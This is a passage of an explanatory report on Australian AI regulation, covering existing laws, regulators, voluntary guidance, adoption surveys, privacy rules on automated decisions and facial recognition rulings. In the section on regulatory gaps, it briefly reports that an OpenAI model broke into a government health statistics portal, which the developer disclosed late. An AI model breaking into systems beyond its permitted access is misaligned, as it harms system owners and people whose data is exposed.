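# How Australia governs artificial intelligence: existing law, its gaps and the proposed national framework

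## The laws, public bodies and decisions that shape AI policy in Australia

Australia governs artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through laws that its parliaments wrote for other purposes. AI here means software that learns from data to produce predictions, text, images or decisions. Australia has no general AI statute like the one the European Union adopted in 2024. A bank that uses a machine-learning model to score loan applicants, for example, must follow much the same financial, privacy and discrimination law as a bank whose clerks score them by hand. Existing regulators enforce these laws, each in its own field, and voluntary guidance covers some of what the laws do not.

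During 2026 the federal government decided that this was not enough. In July it announced mandatory national standards for AI, and in November it announced safety duties for the companies that build the most advanced models. As of 6 December 2026, neither is law. The government has promised legislation for 2027, and companies do not have to comply until it passes. However, on 25 November 2026 Parliament passed a digital duty of care, which legally requires online services, including AI chatbots, to prevent foreseeable harm to their users.

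### The Commonwealth and the states

Australia is a federation, and the Constitution of 1901 lists the subjects on which the national (Commonwealth) Parliament may legislate. AI is not listed, so a federal AI law has to rest on subjects that are, such as corporations, interstate and overseas trade, copyright, and "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, and other like services". Together, these powers cover almost any company that sells an AI system or runs an online service. The states keep general power over everything else, including police, public hospitals, schools and land planning, so state law mainly governs how a state police force uses facial recognition. Where a valid federal law and a state law conflict, the federal law prevails.

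In practice, the Commonwealth and the states share responsibility for much of what matters for AI. For example, the Commonwealth can set conditions on data centres' energy and water use, but states and councils approve the buildings. In *AI in Australia's interests*, the July 2026 release that announced the national standards, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton therefore promised to work with the states on where large data centres go, and to take the plan to National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets the state premiers and territory chief ministers. National Cabinet cannot make law, so whatever it agrees has to go back to the parliaments.

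The Australian Consumer Law is a single text that the Commonwealth and every state and territory apply as their own law, so even small changes have to be negotiated. A Treasury review of how it applies to AI found only minor points to clarify, but the government still has to consult the states and territories on them. Workplace safety is mostly state law. In February 2026 New South Wales passed an act on "digital work systems". According to Failure First (2026), it requires employers to prevent AI and automation platforms from creating psychological hazards for workers. A company operating nationally can therefore have an AI-specific duty in one state but not in another.

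### How a federal bill becomes law

A minister usually introduces a bill in the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority. The House debates it, may amend it, and passes it to the Senate, which often sends it to a committee for public hearings. Both houses must agree on the same text. The governor-general then gives royal assent, which turns the bill into an act, and the act's provisions begin on the dates it sets.

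The digital duty of care bill shows how much a bill can change before parliament passes it. The government released a draft in September 2026, and the House amended the bill before the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) appeared in November. The government needed the support of the Greens, a minor party, because no party holds a majority in the Senate and the Liberal opposition was against the bill. According to ABC News' *Australia set to pass digital duty of care law* (2026), the Greens' conditions included raising the maximum penalty from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue and giving people a right to sue social media companies in Australian courts. The government and the Greens reached the deal on 24 November, and *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reported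 the bill's passage the next day.

A law does not always take effect as soon as parliament passes it. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, reported the vote but still called the measure "the pending law". The wait can be long. Some of the privacy rules in a 2024 amending act start only on 10 December 2026, as Mills (2026) notes in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*. The planned AI legislation will have to go through all these steps, and unless the makeup of the Senate changes, the government will again have to negotiate to get it passed. The announcements ministers made in 2026 are therefore only a guide to the eventual law.

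### Technology-neutral law, and who it meets

A technology-neutral law regulates conduct regardless of the technology behind it. For example, a shop breaches the ban on misleading customers whether the false information comes from a salesperson, a printed label or a chatbot. *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the Australian Government's National AI Plan of December 2025, based federal policy on "largely technology-neutral" law, with each regulator responsible for AI harms in its own area.

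Relying on existing law has several advantages. Parliament does not have to define AI, and any definition would date quickly. Regulators already know their industries, and a firm cannot escape a duty by changing its software. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, favoured this approach in an interim report in August 2025. According to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026), the report recommended against mandatory rules for high-risk AI to avoid discouraging innovation.

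The main difficulty is that such laws mostly apply after harm has occurred. Someone has to notice the harm, trace it to a system and bring a complaint, and AI makes each step harder. A British parliamentary inquiry, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), heard that people often do not know an AI system has affected them, and that the systems are too opaque to show why they produced a given result. These problems are not specific to Britain. The National AI Plan acknowledges that many businesses are unsure who is liable when an AI system goes wrong, and that some hold back from using AI for that reason.

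Arguments about liability often use the terms "developer" and "deployer". A developer is an organisation that builds or trains an AI model or system, and a deployer is one that uses an AI system to provide a service or make decisions. For example, a company that trains a language model is a developer, and an insurer that uses the model to answer claims is a deployer. A bank that trains and uses its own fraud detector is both. There are often other firms in between. A software company that adapts another company's model and sells the resulting system to medical clinics is the developer of the system, but not of the model inside it.

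Existing law tends to apply to the deployer, because the deployer has the customers, patients and employees in Australia. The National AI Plan makes a related distinction between "upstream" risks, which come from a model's capabilities and how a developer builds and trains it, and "downstream" harms, which people suffer when someone uses the system. Technology-neutral law deals fairly well with downstream harms, but much less well with a dangerous capability in a model that nobody in Australia has yet used.

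### Statutes, codes and guidance

Australian rules on AI vary widely in legal force. Courts enforce statutes, which are acts of parliament. A regulator's code is more detailed and takes its force from a statute. For example, under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry bodies draft codes and the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, registers them. A company that defies a direction to comply with a code risks a civil penalty. Parliament can also replace codes with statutory duties, and Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) describes the new duty of care as such a replacement. Voluntary guidance is not legally binding, although a court may consider well-known guidance when it decides whether an organisation took reasonable care.

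An instrument called a "standard" may or may not be legally binding. The Voluntary AI Safety Standard of 2024 is guidance, while the prudential standards for banks are binding. The Australian Standards for AI, announced in July 2026, are meant to be binding but are not yet law.

### Three kinds of regulatory gap

Critics and defenders of the present arrangement both talk about "gaps", but they often mean different things. In this report, a regulatory gap is a harm or an actor that the rules fail to reach, which can happen in three ways.

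A model belonging to the American developer OpenAI broke into an Australian health statistics portal in June 2026, but the company did not tell the government until September. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) gives those dates. No AI-specific law required OpenAI to report sooner. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the review that followed recommended that the government consider making such reports mandatory, which suggests that they were not mandatory already.

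In other cases, a rule applies but no one can practically enforce it. The mining magnate Andrew Forrest had to sue Meta, the owner of Facebook, in American courts over scam advertisements that used his likeness, which few victims of such scams could afford to do. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the case was still unresolved.

A rule can also make the wrong party responsible. An employer in New South Wales must now keep its digital work systems from harming staff, even if the developer that sold it a system will not reveal how it works. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found a more general version of this problem in Britain, where it said developers were far too free to pass liability to deployers who are less able to spot or prevent the harm.

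Missing, unenforceable and misplaced rules need different remedies. A missing rule calls for legislation. An unenforceable rule may need only funding, investigative powers or a right to sue in Australia. If a duty is misplaced, Parliament needs to move it. A new AI statute that merely restated existing duties would not fix the enforcement problem.

### The regulators

No Australian regulator has AI as its subject. The bodies below reach it through the fields they already supervise.

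| Field | Regulator | Main law | AI uses within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Office of the Australian Information Commissioner | Privacy Act 1988 | Training models on personal information; facial recognition; entering customer records into a chatbot |
| Consumer | Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), with state and territory agencies | Australian Consumer Law | False claims about AI products; chatbots that mislead buyers; unsafe AI-enabled goods |
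| Online safety | eSafety Commissioner | Online Safety Act 2021 | Sexual deepfakes; "nudify" apps; chatbots that expose children to harmful material |
| Finance | Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC); Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) | Corporations and credit law; prudential standards | Automated lending and financial advice; AI failures that threaten a bank, insurer or pension fund |
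| Medicines and devices | Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) | Therapeutic Goods Act 1989 | Software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment |
| Workplace | Fair Work Commission and Fair Work Ombudsman; federal and state safety regulators | Fair Work Act 2009; work health and safety acts | Dismissals that rest on an algorithm; automated rostering, monitoring and work allocation |
| Human rights | Australian Human Rights Commission | Federal race, sex, disability and age discrimination acts | Hiring, lending or rental tools that disadvantage a protected group |

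One product can fall under several of these. Suppose a retailer buys software that ranks job applicants. The privacy commissioner can ask how the retailer collected the applicants' data. If the rankings disadvantage older people, a rejected applicant can complain to the Human Rights Commission. The Commission tries to settle complaints but cannot rule on them, so an applicant who gets no settlement has to go to court. The ACCC can act if the vendor lied about the software's accuracy. None of these three bodies examines the software before it goes on sale. The TGA is the exception in the table, because a developer must generally have a medical device, including diagnostic software, on the TGA's register before supplying it.

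The federal government has added two bodies that do not regulate. The AI Safety Institute tests AI models and advises the regulators above. The government announced it on 25 November 2025 (MLex, *New AI safety institute to respond to risks, harms, Australian government says*, 2025). The Office of AI, in the prime minister's department, coordinates the design of the national standards. The November 2026 proposal includes a regulator for frontier AI companies, which develop the most technologically advanced models, but creating it would require legislation.

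### The main federal decisions, 2019 to 2026

The federal government came close to adopting binding AI-specific rules in 2024, backed away in 2025 and returned to them in 2026. Baker McKenzie (2026) calls the July 2026 announcement a course correction. But Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future* stresses that the planned standards cover energy, copyright, workforce and security, whereas the 2024 proposal dealt only with safety in high-risk settings. Four of the fifteen decisions listed here produced legislation, none of it a general AI law.

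- November 2019: The government publishes the AI Ethics Principles. Voluntary.
- June 2021: Parliament passes the Online Safety Act, which later supports enforceable codes covering some AI services. Binding law.
- August 2024: Parliament makes it a crime to share sexual deepfakes of a person without consent. Binding law.
- September 2024: The government issues the Voluntary AI Safety Standard and proposes mandatory guardrails, ten duties for high-risk AI. Neither binding.
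- December 2024: The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act becomes law, with some rules delayed to 10 December 2026. Binding law.
- October 2025: The National AI Centre, a federal advisory body, issues the Guidance for AI Adoption, with six recommended practices. Voluntary.
- October 2025: The government rules out a copyright exception for text and data mining. No new law.
- 25 November 2025: The government announces the AI Safety Institute. No new law.
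- December 2025: The National AI Plan keeps existing law as the foundation, without the guardrails. Policy only.
- March 2026: The government publishes expectations for large data centres, which Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points* (2026) classes as guidance. Not binding.
- 15 July 2026: The government announces the Australian Standards for AI and creates the Office of AI. Policy only; legislation due in early 2027.
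- 20 July 2026: Rowland, Wells and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, name five areas for reform, including privacy and automated decisions by federal agencies. Policy only.
- 20 August 2026: Both houses appoint a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which reports in November. Advice only.
- 10 November 2026: The government announces safety duties for frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them. Policy only.
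- 25 November 2026: Parliament passes the digital duty of care. Legislation, binding once it has royal assent and its provisions commence.

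## Voluntary guidance for businesses that build or use AI

Since 2019 the federal government has published three sets of voluntary guidance on AI: a list of broad principles, a detailed standard, and a simplified update of that standard. No regulator enforces them, but they matter because statutes leave organisations to work out most of the everyday running of their AI systems.

### From eight principles to ten guardrails

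*Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists eight aims. AI systems should benefit people, society and the environment, respect human rights and autonomy, treat people fairly, protect privacy and data, and work reliably for their intended purpose. People should be able to find out when AI is interacting with them or significantly affecting them, and to challenge the result. Those responsible for a system should be identifiable and accountable for what it does.

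Few people would object to these principles, but they give a business little to act on. The principle on challenging results applies when a system "significantly impacts" someone, and the department said only that the threshold depends on the context. A lender would learn that rejected applicants need a timely way to challenge the decision, but not who should hear the challenge or what counts as timely. Technology Decisions' *Businesses to trial AI ethics principles* (2019) reported that Telstra, Microsoft, two large banks and a smaller company, Flamingo AI, would test whether the principles worked in practice.

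The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) turned the aims into procedures, which it called guardrails:

1. Put named leaders in charge of AI, adopt a strategy and train staff.
2. Assess and reduce risks, and repeat the assessment over the system's life.
3. Secure systems and data, and know where the data came from.
4. Test systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards.
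5. Make sure a person can intervene.
6. Tell people when AI makes a decision, talks to them or generates content.
7. Give affected people a way to challenge the use or the outcome.
8. Share information about data, models and systems with other firms in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that outsiders can check.
10. Consult the people a system affects, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness.

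The first nine voluntary guardrails closely follow the binding guardrails that the government proposed in the same month. The tenth binding guardrail would have required conformity assessments, which are formal checks that a system meets the rules. Several of the voluntary guardrails use the word "must", although the department states that the standard creates no new legal duties. The department wrote the standard mainly for deployers, because most Australian businesses that deal with AI use systems built by someone else. It promised more for developers in the next version.

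### The six practices of 2025

The next version, renamed *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), appeared on 21 October 2025. The National AI Centre developed it with CSIRO, the national science agency, and condensed the ten guardrails into six practices. Most of the businesses that commented on the 2024 standard had wanted something simpler, especially for small firms. The table matches the guardrails to the practices by subject.

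| Practice (2025) | What an organisation does | Main guardrails absorbed (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Decide who is accountable | Names a senior owner for AI and a person for each system; writes a policy; trains staff | 1 |
| Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Works out whom a system could harm; sets up a way to complain and get a remedy | 7, 10 |
| Measure and manage risks | Screens each use for risk; applies controls; investigates and reports incidents | 2 |
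| Share essential information | Keeps a register of AI systems; tells people about AI use; exchanges information with suppliers and customers | 6, 8, 9 |
| Test and monitor | Tests before deployment; watches performance; protects data and systems | 3, 4 |
| Maintain human control | Gives trained people the power to override or shut down a system; keeps a fallback | 5 |

The guidance has a short version for organisations that are new to AI or use it in low-risk ways, and a longer version for governance and technical specialists and for high-risk uses. The longer version keeps nearly all of the 2024 detail, so the simplification is mostly in the headings and the short version.

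The main additions are for developers. The National AI Centre advises developers of general-purpose models to test for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or giving out information on biological weapons, and to tell customers, researchers and regulators where their training data came from. It asks them to share "as much as possible" but exempts commercially sensitive information, so in practice developers decide what to disclose. It also advises organisations to report serious incidents to regulators or the public within a reasonable time, but the guidance sets no penalty for a delay like OpenAI's after the health portal break-in.

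### Testing before release in a small firm

Suppose a property manager with 25 staff buys a chatbot to answer tenants' repair questions at night. Under the short version of the guidance, the firm would ask the supplier for proof of testing and then run its own tests, because the supplier may never have tried the chatbot on messages like those from this firm's tenants. Under the longer version, the firm would also set its pass marks before testing, and the person accountable for the chatbot would approve its release in writing, with reasons.

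The firm might take 60 messages that tenants sent last year, including ten urgent ones about problems such as a smell of gas or water near a power point. It could require the chatbot to direct all ten urgent messages to the after-hours phone line and answer at least 45 of the other 50 correctly. If the chatbot tells the tenant who smells gas to lodge a request in the morning, it fails the test, even if its other 59 answers are correct. The firm would then ask the supplier to fix the fault and run all 60 messages again before going live.

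The record could fit on two pages of the firm's AI register. It would name the accountable manager, the supplier and the chatbot's version, and describe the chatbot's purpose and known limits. It would also include the test messages, the pass marks, both sets of results, the written approval and the date of the next review. After launch, someone would read a sample of conversations each month, because a supplier update can change the chatbot's answers.

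The numbers here are invented. A real firm would have to choose its own, because the National AI Centre says that tests should reflect the system's use and risks but doesn't set a number of tests or a pass mark. A firm that tested its system with only three easy questions would be ignoring this advice, but nobody checks whether firms follow it.

### How guidance without penalties can have force

Contracts are the most direct way to make the guidance binding. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails* includes separate tips for buyers of AI systems, one of which is to write the risk management processes they agree with a supplier into the contract. Once a supplier has promised to test a system in a certain way, the buyer can sue if it does not. A government agency can do the same by making the practices a condition of a tender. This relies on ordinary contract law,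 so there is little doubt that it works when buyers use it. But some buyers may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. The property manager above probably bought its chatbot on the supplier's standard terms.

Directors have a legal duty to act with care and diligence. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, this means they need a sufficient understanding of the risks of their company's AI and the laws that apply to it. A board unaware of the guidance would find it harder to show this. But directors owe the duty to the company, so a customer harmed by its AI generally cannot enforce it, though the company and the corporate regulator can.

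Negligence law is more useful to that customer. A firm that owes someone a duty of care must take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. A court deciding what was reasonable can consider published guidance, but whether the firm followed it would not by itself settle whether the firm was negligent. The National AI Centre lists both negligence and directors' duties among the laws that may apply to AI, but cites no judgment in which a court relied on the guidance. The nearest Australian precedent is a 2022 cybersecurity case in which the Federal Court declared that RI Advice, a financial advice business, had breached its licence obligations by managing cyber risk inadequately. RI Advice agreed to the declarations, and the case concerned a statutory duty on licence holders, so it is weak evidence of how a judge would treat voluntary AI guidance in a contested negligence case.

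A firm also risks breaching the Australian Consumer Law, which prohibits misleading customers, if it falsely advertises that it follows the guidance.

In 2024 firms also had a reason to start following the standard early, because the department said the standard set expectations for future legislation. That reason weakened when the government dropped the binding guardrails. The standards promised for 2027 may restore it, although they cover different subjects.

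### What firms say and what they do

The most detailed evidence comes from the *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), a survey sponsored by the National AI Centre. Fifth Quadrant, a market research company, ran it online in April and May 2025 with 418 people who lead or strongly influence AI strategy. All worked for organisations with at least 20 employees that were using or introducing AI. The survey predates the six practices, so it measures adoption of the 2024 guardrails.

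Almost all respondents (94%) said that their organisation had some AI standard or guideline in place. Of all respondents, 46% named the AI Ethics Principles and 33% the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. Far fewer reported the specific practices. Fifth Quadrant compared the share who rated their performance in an area at 8 or more out of 10 with the share who had adopted a related practice:

| Area | Rated themselves 8–10 | Related practice | Had adopted it |
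|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 58% | Oversight measures suited to self-learning or autonomous systems | 23% |
| Accountability | 51% | Clearly designated roles for responsible AI | 25% |
| Testing | 54% | Regular, rigorous testing | 34% |
| Transparency | 54% | Telling staff, customers and others about AI use | 41% |
| Records | 52% | Full documentation of AI development | 49% |

The National AI Centre sums up the index's results as a "saying-doing" gap, because 78% of respondents agreed with statements about their ethical performance but only 29% had adopted the relevant practices.

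The gap is probably real, but its size depends on which practice is used for comparison. The oversight question covered mechanisms for human control or intervention, and 37% of respondents had a mechanism for human intervention in AI decisions. With that figure, the gap is 21 percentage points rather than 35.

The overall score is also generous. Fifth Quadrant gives organisations two points for each of 45 practices they have adopted and one for each they plan to adopt, then converts the total to a score out of 100. An organisation that planned all 45 and had adopted none would score 50, enough to be categorised as "Implementing". The average in 2025 was 43, one point lower than in 2024. This does not show that the 2024 standard failed, because the 2025 sample included more newcomers to AI and Fifth Quadrant had changed some questions.

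Nearly 250 organisations later scored themselves with an online version of the index. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports that 45% of them had an AI risk or governance committee, but only 20% had robust processes to detect problems such as declining accuracy in a live system, and only 21% had a remedy for members of the public harmed by a system. Their average score was 44, and Fifth Quadrant takes the closeness to 43 as a sign that both figures describe the country fairly well. That seems too confident, because these organisations chose to take part and their scores were much more spread out than the panel's, with 31% in the lowest category against 17%, and 21% in the highest against 12%.

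Neither sample provides much information about the smallest firms. The National AI Centre also pays for a monthly survey of at least 400 small and medium businesses, weighted by industry, state and size. *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) reports that 43% of them used AI between December 2025 and February 2026. About half of those using AI checked its outputs before they affected customers, and considerably fewer told customers about the AI or gave them a formal way to raise concerns. Formal policies on AI use are even less common. Vido (2026), in *Getting the foundations right for responsible AI in small businesses*, cites a survey by his employer, the accounting software company MYOB, in which 85% of small and medium businesses had none. If that survey included firms that do not use AI, the share without a policy would be lower among firms that do.

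These figures are all self-reported. None of the surveys included inspections of systems or counts of people harmed, so they cannot show whether firms that follow the guidance have fewer failures.

### Speed and low cost against weak incentives

Supporters of voluntary guidance can argue that it adapts quickly, because changing it takes no vote in parliament. The National AI Centre replaced the 2024 standard after little more than a year, in response to comments from business, while the binding version never became law. A small firm can start with a few actions and add more later, and because the practices follow international standards, a company that works in several countries can reuse much of its paperwork. In the Fifth Quadrant index, 52% of the organisations with AI standards credited them with greater efficiency and lower risk, although the firms were judging their own choices.

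Guidance that is easy to revise also gives businesses less reason to invest in following it, because it may soon change again. Revisions can create extra work as well. The National AI Centre published a table to help firms move from the old clauses to the new ones, but some entries point to clauses that do not exist in the new text. A firm that had written the 2024 clause numbers into its contracts or records would have to match some of them by hand, though the errors in the table are easy to correct.

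The main objection to voluntary guidance is that a firm pays for testing and complaint handling, while much of the harm from a bad system falls on tenants, job applicants and others who cannot easily take their business elsewhere, so the guidance works better for practices that protect the firm than for those that protect outsiders. Some survey evidence is consistent with this. Small firms are more likely to check outputs than to set up complaint channels, and in the 2025 index 27% of organisations gave data governance a very high priority for the next year, compared with 19% for letting people contest outcomes.

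Telling people about AI use was among the most common practices in the index, at 41%. The least common, at 21%, was checking a vendor's claims about a system's performance, which mainly protects the buyer. Because this check is in their own interest, firms that skip it probably lack the skill, time or bargaining power to do it, and a penalty alone would not provide these. Free testing tools, or requiring vendors to disclose their test results, might achieve more for such firms than requiring buyers to check the claims.

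Guidance can do very little about businesses that profit from harm, such as those selling apps that make fake nude images of real people. Surveys of responsible AI practice are unlikely to include these businesses, so even a large rise in reported adoption would not show that the worst conduct had become less common.

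## Privacy law and automated decisions about individuals

The Privacy Act 1988 carries penalties, unlike the voluntary guidance. It regulates how organisations handle information about identifiable people, including information that organisations put into AI systems and that those systems produce. Its main rules, the thirteen Australian Privacy Principles (APPs), bind federal agencies, businesses that turn over more than A$3 million a year and some smaller ones. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) enforces them. Its Privacy Commissioner can rule that a business has breached a principle, and the business can then ask the Administrative Review Tribunal to decide the matter again.

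The Australian Privacy Principles regulate data more than decisions. From 10 December 2026, a new rule will require organisations to disclose that they use automated decision-making, which means using a computer program to make a decision or to do something substantially connected with making it. The rule will not give the people affected a new way to challenge the result.

### From collection to decision

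If a life insurer trains a model on its old claims files and then uses the model to score new applicants, different privacy principles apply at different stages.

| Step | Principle | What the insurer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the data | APP 3 | Collect only what it reasonably needs, by lawful and fair means; get consent for sensitive information, such as health or biometric data |
| Collecting the data | APP 5 | Take reasonable steps to tell people about the collection and its purposes |
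| Training the model | APP 6 | Keep to the purpose for which it collected the data, unless it has consent or an exception applies |
| Inferring something new about an applicant | APPs 3 and 10 | Treat the inference as newly collected information; take reasonable steps to make sure it is accurate |
| Deciding on the application | APP 10 | Take reasonable steps to use only accurate, up-to-date, complete and relevant information |
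| Answering the applicant afterwards | APPs 12 and 13 | Give access to the applicant's information and correct errors, with exceptions |
| Throughout | APPs 1 and 11 | Have systems for complying; publish a privacy policy; secure the data, and destroy or de-identify what it no longer needs |

APP 3 applies even to information that anyone can see online. In 2021 the commissioner found that Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search tool from photographs on public websites, had collected sensitive information without consent, and a tribunal agreed in 2023. An ordinary web form can also fail the test of reasonable need. *A new era for privacy* (Rountree, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) describes a ruling against the rental application service 2Apply, in which the commissioner objected to unnecessary questions and to page designs that pushed applicants into answering them. The company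 has appealed.

Training is harder to fit within the rules, because developers often want to use data that was collected for another purpose. The insurer collected its claims files to pay claims. Without consent, it can generally reuse the health information in them only for a directly related purpose that the claimants would reasonably expect. A person who claimed for cancer treatment in 2015 probably did not expect the insurer to use the file to help price other people's policies. The insurer's best option is to de-identify the files, since the principles do not cover data that no longer relate to an identifiable person. The radiology company I-MED did this when it supplied patients' scans to the developer Annalise.ai without asking the patients. The OAIC closed its inquiries in 2025, satisfied that the scans had been adequately de-identified.

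If an insurer uses a model to infer from an applicant's shopping that she has depression, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) considers the insurer to have collected health information about her, which generally requires her consent. The inference is personal information even if it is wrong, because the Privacy Act covers opinions whether or not they are true. It may also count as personal information without a name attached. In rulings on the telehealth company Medmate and the fertility provider Monash IVF, the OAIC treated online tracking data as personal information because it singled people out.

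If an insurer wrongly records an applicant as a smoker and refuses cover, the applicant can have the record corrected, but no privacy principle obliges the insurer to reconsider its refusal. The insurer may also withhold the applicant's score if releasing it would reveal an internal evaluation from a commercially sensitive decision process.

### The rule on automated decisions

The new rule adds to what APP 1 requires in a privacy policy. Under the test in the OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), an organisation must disclose a type of decision if it has arranged for a computer program to make the decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it; if the program uses personal information about the individual; and if the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect that person's rights or interests.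 The rule also covers favourable decisions and failures to decide. Examples include decisions on a housing benefit, a life insurance contract or access to health care.

The rule can apply even if the program does not use AI and a human makes the final decision. The OAIC gives the example of a spreadsheet that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline. The rule applies if the score is a key factor in whom staff help first, but not if the spreadsheet only works out a caller's age from a date of birth. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision-making transparency under the Privacy Act* points out that the rule also covers decisions made after 10 December with data the organisation collected years earlier.

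The policy must list the kinds of personal information that the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds in which they play a substantial and direct part. The life insurer might comply by stating that its software uses age, occupation and medical history to score applications, and that staff rely on the score when they accept or refuse cover. It would not have to tell an applicant that the software had scored her, what score she got or what lowered it, and it could leave out commercially confidential details.

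The rule gives people no right to an explanation, to human review or to object. The OAIC calls it less onerous than Western Australia's rule for that state's public sector, which started on 1 July 2026. Under the state rule, organisations must notify people, explain the automation on request and let them ask for a human to intervene. The OAIC also reports that 89% of Australians think they should have the right to know when an automated decision that could affect them uses their information. A general statement in a privacy policy only partly meets that expectation. It may be more useful to regulators, journalists and consumer groups, who can compare policies across an industry and ask why one insurer scores applicants on data that others do not use.

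The duty to disclose falls on whoever "arranged for" the program, usually the deployer. An employer that buys a tool to rank job applicants has to disclose it, but a company that only develops and hosts such software for others does not. The employer therefore has to find out what its supplier's product does, but the rule gives it no power to require the supplier to provide this information.

Some of the boundaries were still unclear in May 2026, when the OAIC sought views on an invented aged-care agency whose staff use a chatbot to summarise applications and recommend who is eligible. It also asked about a bookseller that charges a customer in a wealthy postcode A$100 for a book that costs someone else A$35. DECA (2026), an industry group for digital businesses, wanted worked examples and definite answers that most companies could use without a lawyer. BSA, which represents software companies,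 stressed that disclosure should not compromise security or intellectual property. The OAIC released its *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) on 30 September, ten weeks before the start date.

Enforcement may be stricter than the rule's modest content suggests. According to *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure* (Neely, 2026), a policy that lacks required content can bring penalties of up to A$66,000 even if nobody has complained or suffered harm. Neely also says that the OAIC checked about 60 organisations' policies this year and found many deficient. On 3 December the OAIC (2026) announced its first infringement and compliance notices under the powers Parliament gave it in 2024. Those notices cannot concern the new rule, which had not yet started. The OAIC can easily check whether a policy has a section on automated decisions, but it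 would have to examine the business itself to learn whether that section is complete.

### Exemptions and the right to sue

Most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less are exempt from the Privacy Act. The main exceptions are health services, businesses that trade in personal information and contractors to the federal government. A small physiotherapy clinic that uses AI to write up its notes must therefore follow the Act's privacy principles, but a small shop that uses AI to profile its customers usually need not. The exemption reduces paperwork for small firms, but turnover is a poor measure of privacy risk when a few people with a cheap AI service can process thousands of records.

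Private employers are also exempt when they use an employee's existing records for something directly related to the employment. In *Lee v Superior Wood* (2019), a full bench of the Fair Work Commission held that this exemption did not cover information the employer had yet to collect. It found that a Queensland sawmill had unfairly dismissed Jeremy Lee for refusing to use a fingerprint scanner. On that reasoning, an employer needs consent to start scanning workers' faces but can probably run existing performance reviews through a model that recommends promotions. The exemption may also exclude such promotion decisions from the new transparency rule. Unsuccessful job applicants are better protected because they never had an employment relationship with the firm.

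Since June 2025 people have also been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy, under a statutory tort (a civil wrong created by legislation) in the 2024 amendments. The plaintiff does not have to prove any loss, but must show that the defendant intruded on their seclusion, for example by secretly filming them at home, or misused information about them. The plaintiff must also show that a person in their position would reasonably have expected privacy, that the invasion was serious, and that the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly. The public interest in the plaintiff's privacy must outweigh any competing public interest, such as freedom of expression.

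The tort covers some people the principles do not, because a plaintiff can sue a small business, an employer or a private individual. Someone who used an AI tool to identify a stranger from a photograph and published her medical history could be liable. But the tort does not cover carelessness, which probably causes many privacy failures in AI systems. If the life insurer's chatbot revealed one customer's diagnosis to another because nobody had tested it properly, the first customer could complain to the OAIC but would struggle to win under the tort without evidence of recklessness.

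### Facial recognition at Bunnings and Kmart

The hardware chain Bunnings used facial recognition in 62 of its stores for a period between 2018 and 2021. To stop violence and theft by repeat offenders, the system compared an image of each person entering, taken from security footage, with a database of people Bunnings considered high-risk. In November 2024 the commissioner ruled against the company. As Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* recounts, she found that customers had not consented and mostly could not have known about the scanning, that staff training and written policies were lacking, and that scanning everyone was out of proportion to the problem.

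Between June 2020 and July 2022, the discount department store Kmart scanned everyone who entered 28 of its stores, and everyone who came to the returns counter, to catch people making fraudulent refund claims. In a ruling published in September 2025, the commissioner found that Kmart had also collected biometric information unlawfully. In her view, the system did little to prevent fraud, Kmart had less intrusive options, and it had scanned many thousands of people it had no reason to suspect.

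Both companies relied on an exception that allows an organisation to collect sensitive information without consent when it reasonably believes this is necessary to deal with suspected unlawful activity. On 4 February 2026 the tribunal accepted that the exception applied to Bunnings. According to Bright Law's *Case note*, the tribunal considered facial recognition a suitable and effective response to crime by repeat offenders. But it upheld the findings that Bunnings had failed to notify customers properly and should have made a "formal, structured and documented" assessment of the risks, as quoted by the OAIC.

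According to LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful*, the tribunal endorsed the commissioner's framework for applying the exception but differed from her on the facts. They considered much the same questions about the same cameras and reached opposite conclusions, and the tribunal's decision came more than four years after Bunnings had stopped using the system. A retailer in 2018 could not have worked out from the Act whether it could lawfully scan its customers' faces.

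Bunnings could have known that it needed clear signs, an accurate privacy policy and a written risk assessment. It lost on these points before both the commissioner and the tribunal, and all of them would have cost little to fix in advance. The principles were therefore fairly clear about procedure but gave poor guidance on whether the practice itself was lawful.

The ruling relied on the threats that Bunnings' own staff and customers faced, and a shop worried about refund fraud would have a weaker case. The "free-for-all" in Monash University's title therefore seems too strong a prediction. The OAIC has rewritten its guidance to apply the ruling, and *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* still describes the bar as high. The greater risk is that a retailer will decide its circumstances are close enough to Bunnings' and start using facial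 recognition before establishing that it can justify doing so. The precedents would do little to deter it, since the commissioner's rulings fined neither company.

### The second round of reform

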